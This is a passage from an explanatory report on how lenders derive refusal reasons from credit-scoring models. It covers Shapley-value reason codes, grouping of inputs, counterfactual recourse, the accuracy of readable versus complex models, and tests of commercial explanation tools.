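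Even lenders that follow this advice can get different reasons. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained a boosted-tree model on simulated credit bureau records and set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with two sets of 50 people who had only just passed. One set was random, and the other contained the people whose records the model's trees most often sorted into the same final groups as the applicant's. One refused applicant was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit and had an account at least 90 days past due.

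| | Random set | Most similar set |
|---|---|---|
| Average card use in the set | 53% | 27% |
| Share of the set with an account 30 or more days past due | 54% | 100% |
| Log-odds due to late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Log-odds due to card limit, balance and use | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total difference, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large, but the top reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants in their sample. Because they had created the data themselves, they could replace the trained model with the true risks, which changed the top reason for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of reference group mattered much more than the model's errors. Real lenders may see more or fewer changes, but a rule to compare refused applicants with those who barely passed does not determine the reasons.

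The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, which counted against them by 0.40 compared with the random set. The researchers had built in a pattern in which newer credit files carried less risk among people with high card use. A notice listing "length of credit history" would have described the model accurately, but it would probably have baffled the applicant.

### Grouping inputs into reason codes

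A model may have dozens of inputs on the same subject, while a notice has room for only four or five reasons. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant with eight inputs that count against them:

| Reason code | Shapley values of the inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Too many recent delinquencies on credit card accounts | 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Credit utilization too high | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
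| Unsecured balances too high | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without grouping, late card payments would take the top four places and the applicant would learn nothing about the other problems. Lenders can start by grouping inputs that developers derived from the same measure, such as the average, highest and lowest card balance. Some also look for correlated inputs, but FinRegLab warns that correlation alone does not justify grouping them.

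Lenders also differ in how they rank the groups. Wang and colleagues reported the code of whichever single input had the largest Shapley value. If four inputs on late payments had values of 0.1 each and one on bank balances had 0.3, their method would report the code for bank balances. Adding up the values for each code would instead put late payments first, with 0.4.

FinRegLab says that lenders can add the Shapley values of inputs that share a reason code, because the values keep their meaning when summed. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the sum generally differs from the value the group gets when the software switches its inputs together. Suppose three inputs add 6 to the log-odds only if all three are adverse. Two of them share a reason code, and a fourth input adds 3.5 by itself. Each of the three gets 2, so the shared code totals 4 and ranks first. If the software switches the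 pair together, the pair and the third input get 3 each, and the fourth input ranks first. Both methods account for the full difference of 9.5, so arithmetic alone doesn't determine which is right. Lenders that use Tree SHAP will usually add the values, because its standard output is one value per input.

Grouping can also hide what drove a decision. FinRegLab sees a particular risk in codes that combine very different inputs or data from different sources. If a lender groups postal code and time at the current address under "residence history", an applicant refused almost entirely because of postal code would see a reason that sounds harmless. Opposite effects within a group can also cancel out. If high card use adds 0.5 and a low card balance subtracts 0.4, a code that covers both adds only 0.1 and may not appear among the reasons given. If the bureau had recorded the card limit incorrectly,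 the applicant would then have no reason to check it.

FinRegLab suggests that lenders test a reason by replacing all the inputs behind it with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant and scoring the result. The score should improve and the reason should drop in the ranking. The lender can repeat the test with reasons that missed the list, which should improve the score less. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test provides no perfect ground truth, partly because related inputs may belong to different codes. The test would also miss the problem with "residence history", because replacing the postal code and the time at the address together would improve the score, so the misleading code would pass.

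Reasons also vary with the model. Wang and colleagues compared the reason codes from a scorecard with those from boosted trees for the same loans. The codes matched about 52% of the time in the riskiest tenth of loans and 42% in the safest tenth. Both sets could be accurate because each describes a different model, so the main reason on a notice is not a settled fact about the applicant's finances.

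### Wording the notice

The lender then has to turn each code into a phrase. Many notices don't say whether a value was too high or too low, and US law allows this, but FinRegLab notes that some lenders add the direction to make the notice more useful. Adding it is risky if the model treats both extremes as bad signs. Someone who hardly uses their cards might then be told that they use them too much. Lenders can avoid this by writing a separate phrase for each case and checking which one applies, or by putting a monotonic constraint on the input so that only one extreme can count against the applicant.

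Missing data can also cause a model to learn the wrong direction for an input's effect. At QuickBooks Capital, about 85% of records lacked the data for one input. Wang and colleagues warn that if developers enter zero for missing values, the model may learn the relationship backwards and produce incorrect reasons. They suggest adding a separate input that shows whether the data are missing.

FinRegLab also advises lenders to use plain language. "You are using too much of your available credit" is easier to understand than "high credit utilization", and "score component PQR below threshold" is useless to almost everyone. If the debt-to-income ratio led to the refusal, the lender can state whether the debt was too high or the income too low. Few lenders seem to test their wording on customers. Some have asked the CFPB for a longer list of sample reasons, while others worry that standard phrases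 would discourage them from using new kinds of data.

### What it means for reasons to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved for a particular applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this definition is incomplete unless it specifies what the explanation means. A list of reasons might mean that the high risk score depended on the listed factors, so that removing them would lower it, or that those factors were enough to produce a high score by themselves. They show that common tests of these two claims can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

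They apply this argument to the Wells Fargo method, for which the bank later filed a patent application. In their example, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
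| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting card use alone would remove the whole joint effect and lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. Suppose the applicant's log-odds were 3.5 above the cut-off and the bureau had misreported their card use. Correcting that error would get them the loan, and correcting either listed factor alone would not, but the notice gives them no reason to check their card use.

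The lender can't solve this by ranking factors by how much correcting each one would help. Suppose the model adds the 4 if the history is short, card use is high, or both. An applicant with both problems gains nothing by correcting only one, so both factors would rank at zero despite the large penalty. The Shapley values would still be 2 each. An applicant with those values might therefore be able to remove the penalty by fixing either factor, or might have to fix both.

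Shanklin and colleagues conclude that Shapley values need a further justification before lenders use them to choose reasons. The values divide responsibility for a score difference without counting any effect twice, which is one reasonable meaning of "principal reason". US rules don't specify that meaning, and a different one would better help people find errors. A notice with four reasons would have listed every factor in this example, but the problem returns when a model has more factors than the notice can list. A lender could at least detect such cases by correcting each factor alone, which takes only one extra score per factor.

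### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) illustrates a counterfactual explanation with someone who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Software can find such explanations by searching for the profile closest to the applicant's that the model would approve. The lender doesn't have to disclose the model or know why people default. The paper suggests giving several counterfactuals, because the smallest change may not be the most useful.

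Researchers use the word "recourse" for a person's ability to reverse a decision by changing something. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that the usual ways of choosing reasons in consumer finance can produce "reasons without recourse", which highlight inputs that the applicant can't change or that wouldn't lead to approval if changed. Such a reason may still be accurate, as when a lender refuses someone because of a past bankruptcy.

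Davis and colleagues generated suggestions for home-equity borrowers, using limits based on lending knowledge to keep them practical. They found at least one suggestion for 99% of the people in their test data. This shows that the search can nearly always find changes that would reverse a refusal, but not that borrowers could make them. Some recommendations are also very long, and *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) considers the objection that nobody can act on a list of 13 changes. When the researchers kept only the three most influential changes, between 70% and 100% of the recommendations still worked, depending on the test. With eight changes, at least 97% did.

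Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that such explanations are useful only under conditions that often don't hold. One condition is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that $5,000 more income would have been enough. The applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again. The lender refuses again because the model also uses time in the current job, which has dropped to zero. If the applicant had waited for a raise, their time in the job would have grown as well, and less than $5,000 might have been enough. The lender's original statement was true with all other inputs held constant, but the applicant could not hold them constant.

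To find the closest approved profile, the software also needs a common scale for inputs such as income and time in a job, usually based on the spread of values in the lender's data. One lender might treat a year in a job as equal to $5,000 of income and another as equal to $10,000, so they could recommend different changes to the same person. Neither scale measures how hard the changes would be for that person. The lender also knows little about the rest of the applicant's life, so it may recommend staying in a job to improve a credit score when the applicant needs another employer's health insurance.

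The lender may also retrain the model before the applicant has finished making the changes a counterfactual suggests. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep. If the model scores people with two to four years in a job above those with five or more, an applicant who waits too long will pass the preferred range. Loans also differ in price, so a counterfactual might show how to qualify for an expensive loan when the applicant wanted a cheap one. A lender that chooses which counterfactual to describe could choose the one that earns it the most.

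These objections are strongest when people use counterfactuals as advice and matter much less when they use them to find errors, because correcting a wrong entry can leave everything else unchanged. Several of the objections also apply to principal reasons. "Income insufficient" could lead the same applicant to change jobs without knowing how much income would be enough. A lender can deal with overshooting by making the model monotonic, and with retraining by keeping its promise for a fixed period.

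Deciding what to disclose is harder to fix. A lender that offers more counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, lets people apply their knowledge of their own lives, but it also reveals more of the model. If it discloses only the easiest changes, it may hide that the refusal was mainly due to something the applicant can't change. Barocas and colleagues consider this important to know for anyone who wants to contest a decision. A list of principal reasons can be better than a counterfactual for that purpose.

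### Three questions that need different answers

People who ask why they were refused may want to know what the model used, what would have changed the result, or what makes borrowers default. The scorecard applicant from the earlier sections, who had 587 points against a cut-off of 600, would get three different answers about their credit inquiries. The scorecard did use them, but restoring the 8 points the applicant lost for them would have raised the score only to 595. Inquiries probably don't cause default either. They show that someone has been looking for credit, as people in financial trouble often do. Someone who stops applying for credit may therefore gain points without becoming more likely to repay.

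Evidence about risk is also different from an explanation of the model. Sudjianto and Burakov measure how much one group of inputs adds to the evidence of default when the lender already knows the rest of the record. Suppose people with otherwise identical records have a 10% default risk, and the applicant's card data raise it to 20%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, or 0.81 in log-odds. For the applicant in their example, the true figures in log-odds were 1.05 for the card data and 2.01 for late payments, calculated without a reference profile. But a lender can't just put these results in a notice, because its model may rely on a factor more or less than the evidence warrants. The results also don't prove that either factor causes default.

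US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants which factors the model used, but not how to qualify. The CJEU also requires an explanation of what the model used, but suggested that it might be enough to tell applicants how different data would have changed the result. Neither the US notice rules nor the CJEU's judgment requires proof that a factor causes default. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant information, but a factor can be relevant because it predicts default, even if it doesn't cause it.

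A lender that wants to help more than the law requires can answer the first two questions separately. It could tell the applicant with 587 points that their inquiries lowered the score, and that fewer inquiries alone would not have been enough for approval. Without the second statement, the applicant might wait six months for the inquiries to drop out of the count and then be refused again.

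## How much accuracy a readable model gives up

A lender that uses a readable model can take the reasons for a decision directly from the score, but the model may predict less accurately. In comparisons on the same loan data, the gap in AUC between logistic regression and the best complex model ranges from zero to about 0.06. On some of the data, a more accurate readable model than logistic regression matched the best complex model.

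Researchers usually report AUC because the share of correct predictions is misleading when most borrowers repay. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) uses data in which 21.8% of borrowers defaulted, so a model that predicts repayment for everyone would be right 78% of the time without identifying a single defaulter.

### What an AUC gap means for a lender

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The default rate within twelve months was 15.2%. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734, and a neural network had 0.792.

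To turn that gap into loans, we need an assumption about how the scores are spread. Suppose the risk scores of repayers and of defaulters each follow a bell curve of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is then:

distance = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is 0.88 for logistic regression and 1.15 for the neural network. Of 10,000 applicants, 1,520 would default and 8,480 would repay. The table starts from a cut-off at which logistic regression approves 7,000 of the 10,000 applicants.

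| | Logistic regression | Neural network, same approvals | Neural network, same default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 7,000 | 7,000 | 8,070 |
| Defaults among them | 635 | 509 | 732 |
| Default rate | 9.1% | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Repayers refused | 2,115 | 1,989 | 1,142 |

For every 10,000 applicants, the lender could avoid 126 defaults, about a fifth of the total, or approve 1,070 more people at the same default rate. If each default cost $2,000, avoiding those 126 would save $252,000. These figures are rough because real scores don't follow perfect bell curves.

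Most of the gaps below are much smaller. If 20% of applicants would default and the lender approves 70% of all applicants, raising the AUC from 0.665 to 0.674 reduces defaults by about 2%, from 1,043 to 1,021 per 10,000 applicants.

A gap that small can also be chance. The German credit dataset, which many studies use, has 1,000 loans. If researchers test a model on half of them, with 150 defaulters and 350 repayers, and find an AUC of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.046, by the formula used in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. Comparing two models on the same loans is more precise, but a lead of half a point on such data still means little.

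### The older benchmarks

In *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (2015), Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight sets of consumer loans, with 690 to 150,000 cases each. They repeatedly split each set in half at random, built the models on one half and tested them on the other.

In a ranking averaged over six measures, logistic regression came 16th, behind neural networks (14th) and random forests (12th). Ensembles that combine several kinds of model took the top eleven places. More complex methods did not always rank higher than logistic regression. Stochastic gradient boosting, which uses boosted trees, came 19th. Of two complex methods that pick different models for each applicant, one came 32nd and the other last.

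The researchers also estimated the cost of wrong decisions, assuming that a bad loan costs between 2 and 50 times as much as refusing a good customer. On average, wrong decisions cost 3.4% less with neural networks than with logistic regression, 4.8% less with the top-ranked ensemble and 5.7% less with random forests. The ensemble was the most accurate method, but random forests' errors cost less than the ensemble's once a bad loan cost about eleven times as much as refusing a good customer.

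Lessmann and colleagues consider savings of several percent worthwhile for lenders that make huge numbers of decisions, but acknowledge that laboratory tests may overstate the advantage of advanced methods. They fitted every model automatically, testing 171 versions of the neural network and one of plain logistic regression, without the manual work that usually goes into a scorecard.

For a 2018 challenge, FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, released about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 inputs from credit bureau files. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind within two years, and to explain their predictions. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry that won a recognition award from FICO. The model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such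 as delinquency, builds a small scorecard for each and combines the ten results in a final formula.

Each competing model was tested twice, once on the original inputs and once on inputs divided into bins, such as "average account age below 48 months", with separate indicators for missing values. The figures are AUCs averaged over ten random splits.

| Model | Original inputs | Binned inputs |
|---|---|---|
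| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |
| Two-layer readable model | – | 0.806 |

XGBoost beat logistic regression by 1.1 points on the original inputs. Binning the inputs removed that lead, and the remaining differences between XGBoost, logistic regression and the two-layer model were not statistically significant. A researcher who skipped the binning would have attributed the lost accuracy to the model's readability rather than to poor data preparation.

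The comparison has weaknesses. Boosted trees learn thresholds during training, so binning the inputs first should add little. XGBoost's 1.8-point gain from binning therefore suggests that it was performing below its best on the original inputs. About half of the people in the data defaulted, far more than in most applicant pools. And with 23 carefully prepared inputs and 10,000 cases, a complex model had little extra to learn.

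### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) used a complex model to help design a readable one. They trained the models on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans issued from then until December 2018. With all 87 inputs, the AUC was 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.674 for an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per input.

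They then ranked the inputs by their Shapley values in XGBoost and gave the readable models only the highest-ranked ones. Performance hardly improved beyond about ten inputs. Adding up to nine interactions between pairs of inputs raised their measure of how well the model flagged defaulters by at most 0.4%. One interaction in the larger model implied that people with high incomes and small loans were riskier than people with low incomes and large loans, which would be hard to defend in a refusal notice.

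Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their starting models extensively, so a better-tuned XGBoost might have performed best. They also counted only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the platform had written off. The test set is therefore unusual, because it includes recent loans only if they ended early.

In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) used more detailed data to predict which customers of the Danish lender Nykredit would default within a year. For comparison, an ordinary logistic regression used three inputs chosen from 50 summaries of month-end account data, and XGBoost used all 50. The new model is also a logistic regression, but it uses daily account histories and learns how much weight to give each point in the past. If two customers have the same funds available today, it can assign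 a higher risk to the one whose funds have been falling.

On 25,285 customers held out for testing, the AUC was 0.890 for ordinary logistic regression, 0.894 for XGBoost and 0.900 for the new model. The new model's lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant. With month-end data only, its AUC fell to 0.892, so most of its advantage came from the daily records. XGBoost was not given those records and might also have improved with them. The study shows that better data can make up for a simpler model, but not that the simpler model performs better when both have the same data. All the customers had held a loan for at least a year, and a lender rarely has such a history for a new applicant.

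In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) tried to improve a scorecard without replacing it. Their hybrid starts with the probability of default from a logistic regression and adds a correction from boosted trees fitted to the regression's errors. On data from 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, about 22% of whom defaulted the next month, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.719, XGBoost 0.775 and the hybrid 0.776.

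The hybrid gained this accuracy by becoming less readable. For 65% of the card holders, the correction was so large that the researchers classed the prediction as driven by machine learning. These were mostly safe customers, with a default rate of 12.5%, compared with 69.5% among the 6% whose predictions were fully readable. A lender would refuse mainly people with high predicted risk, so a smaller share of its refusal notices would depend on the opaque part than the 65% suggests. But this pattern is partly a result of the measure, which compares the correction with the regression's probability, so the same correction counts as smaller when that probability is high.

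To study models for people with thin credit files, Kanziga and colleagues used a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.854, XGBoost 0.873 and the hybrid 0.869. However, the models predicted who had a bank account, not who would repay a loan. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a prediction driven by the hybrid's opaque correction, and people with no more than primary education were 32 points more likely than those with secondary education. A lender using such a hybrid might therefore give its weakest explanations to people it had hoped to bring into the credit system.

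Readable models can also become too crude. Lumadjeng and colleagues, whose simplified equations appeared earlier, measured the loss of accuracy with the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing gets a score equal to the share of borrowers who default.

| Form of the model | 395,492 loans, 10.1% default | 30,000 card accounts, 22.1% default |
|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 0.380 |
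| Pruned equation | 0.885 | 0.377 |
| Direction of each effect only | 0.642 | 0.381 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.303 |
| Tally of conditions | 0.300 | 0.334 |

Reducing each input to a yes-or-no condition caused the largest losses in accuracy. These losses don't show that scorecards in general are inaccurate, because the researchers deliberately split each input at its median instead of looking for the best thresholds. In the FICO data, well-chosen bins improved the predictions. The score of 0.886 also doesn't show how well a model would predict when a lender has to decide, because the inputs include the interest received so far and the size of the last payment, which the lender doesn't know when a person applies.

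The next table collects the AUC results for default.

| Study and data | Logistic regression | Best complex model | Best other readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, FICO, binned inputs | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| Schwartz and colleagues, Lending Club | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.674 |
| Brunholm and colleagues, Nykredit | 0.890 | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| Kanziga and colleagues, Taiwan | 0.719 | 0.775 | None tested |
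| Alcarva, Southern Europe | 0.734 | 0.792 | None tested |

The large gaps appear only in the two studies where logistic regression was the only readable model.

### Why the gap varies

Part of the accuracy gap between simple and complex models comes from how much effort researchers put into each. Binning added 3 points to logistic regression on the FICO data, more than the gap between model types in three of the five studies. Researchers who propose a complex method have little reason to work as hard on the simple model they compare it with, and Lessmann and colleagues warn that authors tend to tune their own method more than its rivals.

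The choice of data can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. In *CredWise* (2026), adding a loan's interest rate, instalment and risk grade raised the AUC from 0.699 to 0.720. A lender normally sets the rate and grade after assessing the borrower, so those inputs already reflect the lender's judgement of the same risk. Accuracy figures from a study that includes them can't be compared with figures from one that leaves them out.

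Alternative data can help any kind of model. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) added ten alternative attributes to basic personal data for simulated residents of Istanbul, and even single decision trees and random forests gained 3 to 7 points. The researchers generated the data themselves, so the size of the gain is not evidence about real borrowers. Raw transactions are harder for readable models to use, because someone first has to condense thousands of entries into a few meaningful measures. A neural network can look for patterns directly in the entries, including patterns nobody thought to measure.

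Complex models also need enough defaults to learn from. In the four-group example from earlier, 8% of light card users with short histories defaulted and 20% of heavy users did. With 1,000 borrowers in each group, the difference is obvious. With 40, it would be about three defaults against eight, which could easily be chance. More inputs give a complex model more possible interactions to find, but also more chance patterns to mistake for real ones.

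Dataset size alone doesn't predict the gap, though. Brunholm and colleagues trained their models on 73,152 Danish customers, and XGBoost led logistic regression by only 0.4 points. In the Taiwanese data, the lead was 5.6 points with fewer than half as many people. The 50 inputs in the Danish study all summarised five measures of account behaviour, which may have left few interactions between inputs for XGBoost to use.

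### Is the trade-off an illusion?

The FICO results fit Rudin's argument that simple models usually match complex ones on well-prepared data. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the award-winning team's original entry, likewise says that most algorithms perform almost equally well when each input is meaningful in itself.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that explaining can make predictions more accurate. The paper is about "Rashomon" sets, collections of models or explanations that perform about equally well. In Li's system, one language-model agent writes rules from past cases, another predicts new cases from those rules, and a third revises the rules after mistakes. The system repeats this from different starting points and keeps the claims that most of the resulting explanations share. Li reports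 that the system beat both black-box and interpretable models at predicting which bank customers would leave, how long transplant patients would survive and which live streams people would click on.

None of those tasks involves predicting loan default. More importantly, the rules are readable but a language model applies them, so a refused applicant could not use them to work out their own score. Li also calls an explanation faithful if it matches the true patterns in the data, whereas a refusal notice has to match how the model made the decision. The system could therefore be accurate, and its explanations faithful in Li's sense, while the lender remained unsure why the system refused someone.

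In a small simulation in the same paper, Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four inputs and trained five black-box models that all predicted the scores well. Card use mattered slightly more than delinquencies in the formula, but two of the five models reversed that order. If several models predict equally well but the reasons drawn from them differ, a lender can choose one it can read without losing accuracy.

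That argument works only if a readable model is among the equally good ones. Complex models do win some comparisons. The foundation model TabPFN-3 came first in the comparison by Baesens and colleagues, and the gaps in Taiwan and Southern Europe are too large to dismiss. The Taiwan and Southern Europe studies don't prove that a readable model has to lose 5 or 6 points, since neither included an additive model or one with hand-picked interactions. But nobody has shown that such a model would recover the whole difference. A lender with ordinary credit bureau data and good developers can reasonably expect to lose less than one point. With richer data the loss could be larger, and the lender would have to build both models to find out.

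### Who gains from better predictions

More accurate predictions help some groups more than others. Fuster and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch. In Alcarva's data, the logistic regression disadvantaged a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group, although it did not use sensitive attributes. The group's approval rate was 0.67 times that of other applicants, and the ratio fell to 0.58 with the more accurate neural network. If the lender approved 70% of other applicants, it would approve about 47% of the group with the first model and 41% with the second. To correct this, Alcarva gave some past cases more weight during training, which raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. Another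 training method, which penalises a model if its output reveals a person's group, raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, still 3.1 points above the logistic regression. A readable model can therefore still be unfair, and a lender can give up some of a complex model's extra accuracy to narrow the gap between groups.

### What benchmarks cannot show

The most serious limit is that refused applicants have no repayment record. Suppose the lender in the four-group example had always refused heavy card users with short histories. Its records would then cover only the other three groups, with default rates of 4%, 4% and 8%, and would not contain the interaction that gave the tree its advantage. Logistic regression and a decision tree would both fit those rates exactly, so a benchmark would show no loss of accuracy from using the readable model. But both would predict a default rate of 8%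 for the refused group, whose true rate is 20%.

The same problem affects the worked example above. Only applicants who received loans can default, so the 15.2% default rate covers only borrowers, unless someone estimated outcomes for the rest. The full applicant pool is probably riskier, and nobody knows how well either model would rank the people missing from the data. A lender can find out by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses. Estimating the missing outcomes costs less, but the test results then depend partly on the estimates.

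Public datasets also differ from the data lenders use. Lessmann and colleagues reviewed 48 earlier comparisons, which used an average of 1.9 datasets each, with about 6,200 cases and 24 inputs per dataset. Several of these datasets are still in use. They usually contain monthly summaries instead of daily transactions, so researchers can't use them to test how a complex model would perform on a lender's full records. A method may also do well on these datasets partly because researchers have spent years adjusting their methods to the same few thousand loans.

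AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right, and a lender that sets interest rates by risk needs them to be. Alcarva reports a Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, of 0.162 for the logistic regression. This is worse than the 0.129 that would come from predicting 15.2% for every applicant. The model ranked applicants usefully, but a lender would have had to correct its probabilities before using them to set interest rates.

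Finally, most benchmarks split their data at random, so the models train and test on loans from the same period. A lender, however, builds a model on past loans and uses it in an economy that may have changed. If a complex model has learned patterns specific to one period, a random split raises its score. Tests on later data are fairer, and the two in this section do not favour complex models. The explainable boosting machine stayed ahead of XGBoost on later Lending Club loans. Brunholm and colleagues applied their 2017–2019 models unchanged to 177,338 borrowers from 2021 to 2024, and every AUC fell by about one point, to 0.882 for logistic regression, 0.885 for XGBoost and 0.890 for the daily-data model. The models' ranking by AUC stayed the same, although XGBoost's probabilities were slightly more accurate than the other two models'.

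## How well explanation tools perform in controlled tests

A lender that chooses a complex model for its accuracy has to rely on a separate tool to identify the reasons for each refusal. Because nobody has a list of the true reasons, researchers test these tools by changing the inputs they identify and measuring how the score responds, or by running the tool again and checking whether it identifies the same inputs. Some tools based on Shapley values do well in these tests, but even they often give different reasons for the same refusal.

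### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

The most detailed test is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), by FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. It used credit bureau records of about 650,000 people in the United States who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The researchers built four models to predict serious card delinquency, a card write-off or bankruptcy within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs and had AUCs of 0.820 and 0.802. XGBoost and a larger neural network used 652 inputs and had AUCs of 0.871 and 0.860. Because the simple models had far fewer inputs, these gaps don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

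Seven companies took part in the project: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five of them named reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions of LIME and of SHAP, the most common software for Shapley values. The researchers did not reveal which result belonged to which company.

Each tool had to name the four inputs most responsible for a refusal. It did this for 3,000 applicants to whom XGBoost gave a default risk above 10%, which the researchers treated as the cut-off. They then tested the lists in two ways:

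- In the look-alike test, they found another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the look-alike too.
- In the change test, they moved the four inputs, in a favourable direction where possible, and scored the application again. A good list should lower the risk more than four inputs picked at random.

The table gives the averages for each kind of tool. The second row is calculated from the published averages and is approximate.

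| How the tool picked inputs | Complex models: look-alikes approved | Complex models: approved after change | Logistic regression: look-alikes approved | Logistic regression: approved after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values that raised the risk most (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| Largest Shapley values in either direction (2 tools) | 19% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
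| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, the Shapley tools that looked for harmful effects were clearly the best. Changing the inputs they listed also lowered the predicted risk more than changing the inputs most closely correlated with those. Shapley tools that ranked inputs only by the size of their effect did worse than those that looked for harmful effects, probably because such a ranking can include inputs that helped the applicant. For example, a long credit history that greatly reduced someone's risk could appear among the reasons for refusing them. LIME was little better than chance. Open-source tools did about as well as commercial ones, so the method mattered more than the vendor.

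The best tool's changes brought only 15% of the refused applicants below the cut-off. Many had started far above it. A model with 652 inputs also spreads its weight over many measures of the same thing, so lowering one measure of card use does little if the others stay high.

On the logistic regression, the Shapley tools did better than LIME in the look-alike test, but LIME did best in the change test. Shanklin and colleagues describe this kind of conflict between tests. The evaluation is therefore good evidence against using LIME on complex models, where it did badly in both tests, but weaker evidence about simple ones.

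### How often tools name the same reasons

On the complex models, two Shapley tools of the best kind shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs. Two LIME tools shared only 0.3, and the published averages imply about 0.35 for a Shapley tool and a LIME tool. Two lenders could therefore run the same model on the same applicant and send notices with mostly different reasons.

Blattner and colleagues' figures suggest that counting related inputs as one reduces the disagreement among the best tools, but don't support their conclusion that most of it disappears. When the researchers grouped inputs by what they measured, such as loan balances or mild delinquencies, the overlap rose only from 1.8 to 2.25 out of four. Grouping by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but with only four groups, tools will often agree by chance. The inputs that the best tools named in the same position had an average correlation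 of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs, so many were related but far from interchangeable.

The disagreement on the logistic regression is more surprising. Without interactions, an input's Shapley value in log-odds is its weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the reference profile, so tools with the same settings should give identical lists. Yet even with the best kind of tool, the lists shared an average of only 2.4 inputs out of four. The difference probably came from settings such as the reference group. One company also considered only continuous inputs that always push the risk in the same direction.

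### Finding a route to approval

The companies also had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. Blattner and colleagues asked for about four changes but allowed more. On average, the proposals worked for 80% of applicants with the logistic regression, 36% with XGBoost and 27% with the larger neural network. One tool succeeded for 98% of applicants with XGBoost, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person. Another needed only four changes to get every applicant approved by the logistic regression, but about half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

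For roughly a third of the applicants, a company's proposed route to approval included none of the inputs it had listed as reasons for the refusal. A lender therefore shouldn't present a list of principal reasons as a plan for getting approved.

The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so nobody could turn the lists into reason codes. The evaluation therefore tested the lists a notice would be based on, but not the notice itself. A lender could still write a misleading reason code from a good list.

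### Running the same tool twice

Tree SHAP can calculate exact SHAP values for boosted trees. For other models, software usually estimates them, often using a random sample of reference borrowers, and a new sample can change the estimates. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated such estimates five times for the same model and applicant, with 100 borrowers in each sample. For one refused applicant in the German credit data, the top three inputs were the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

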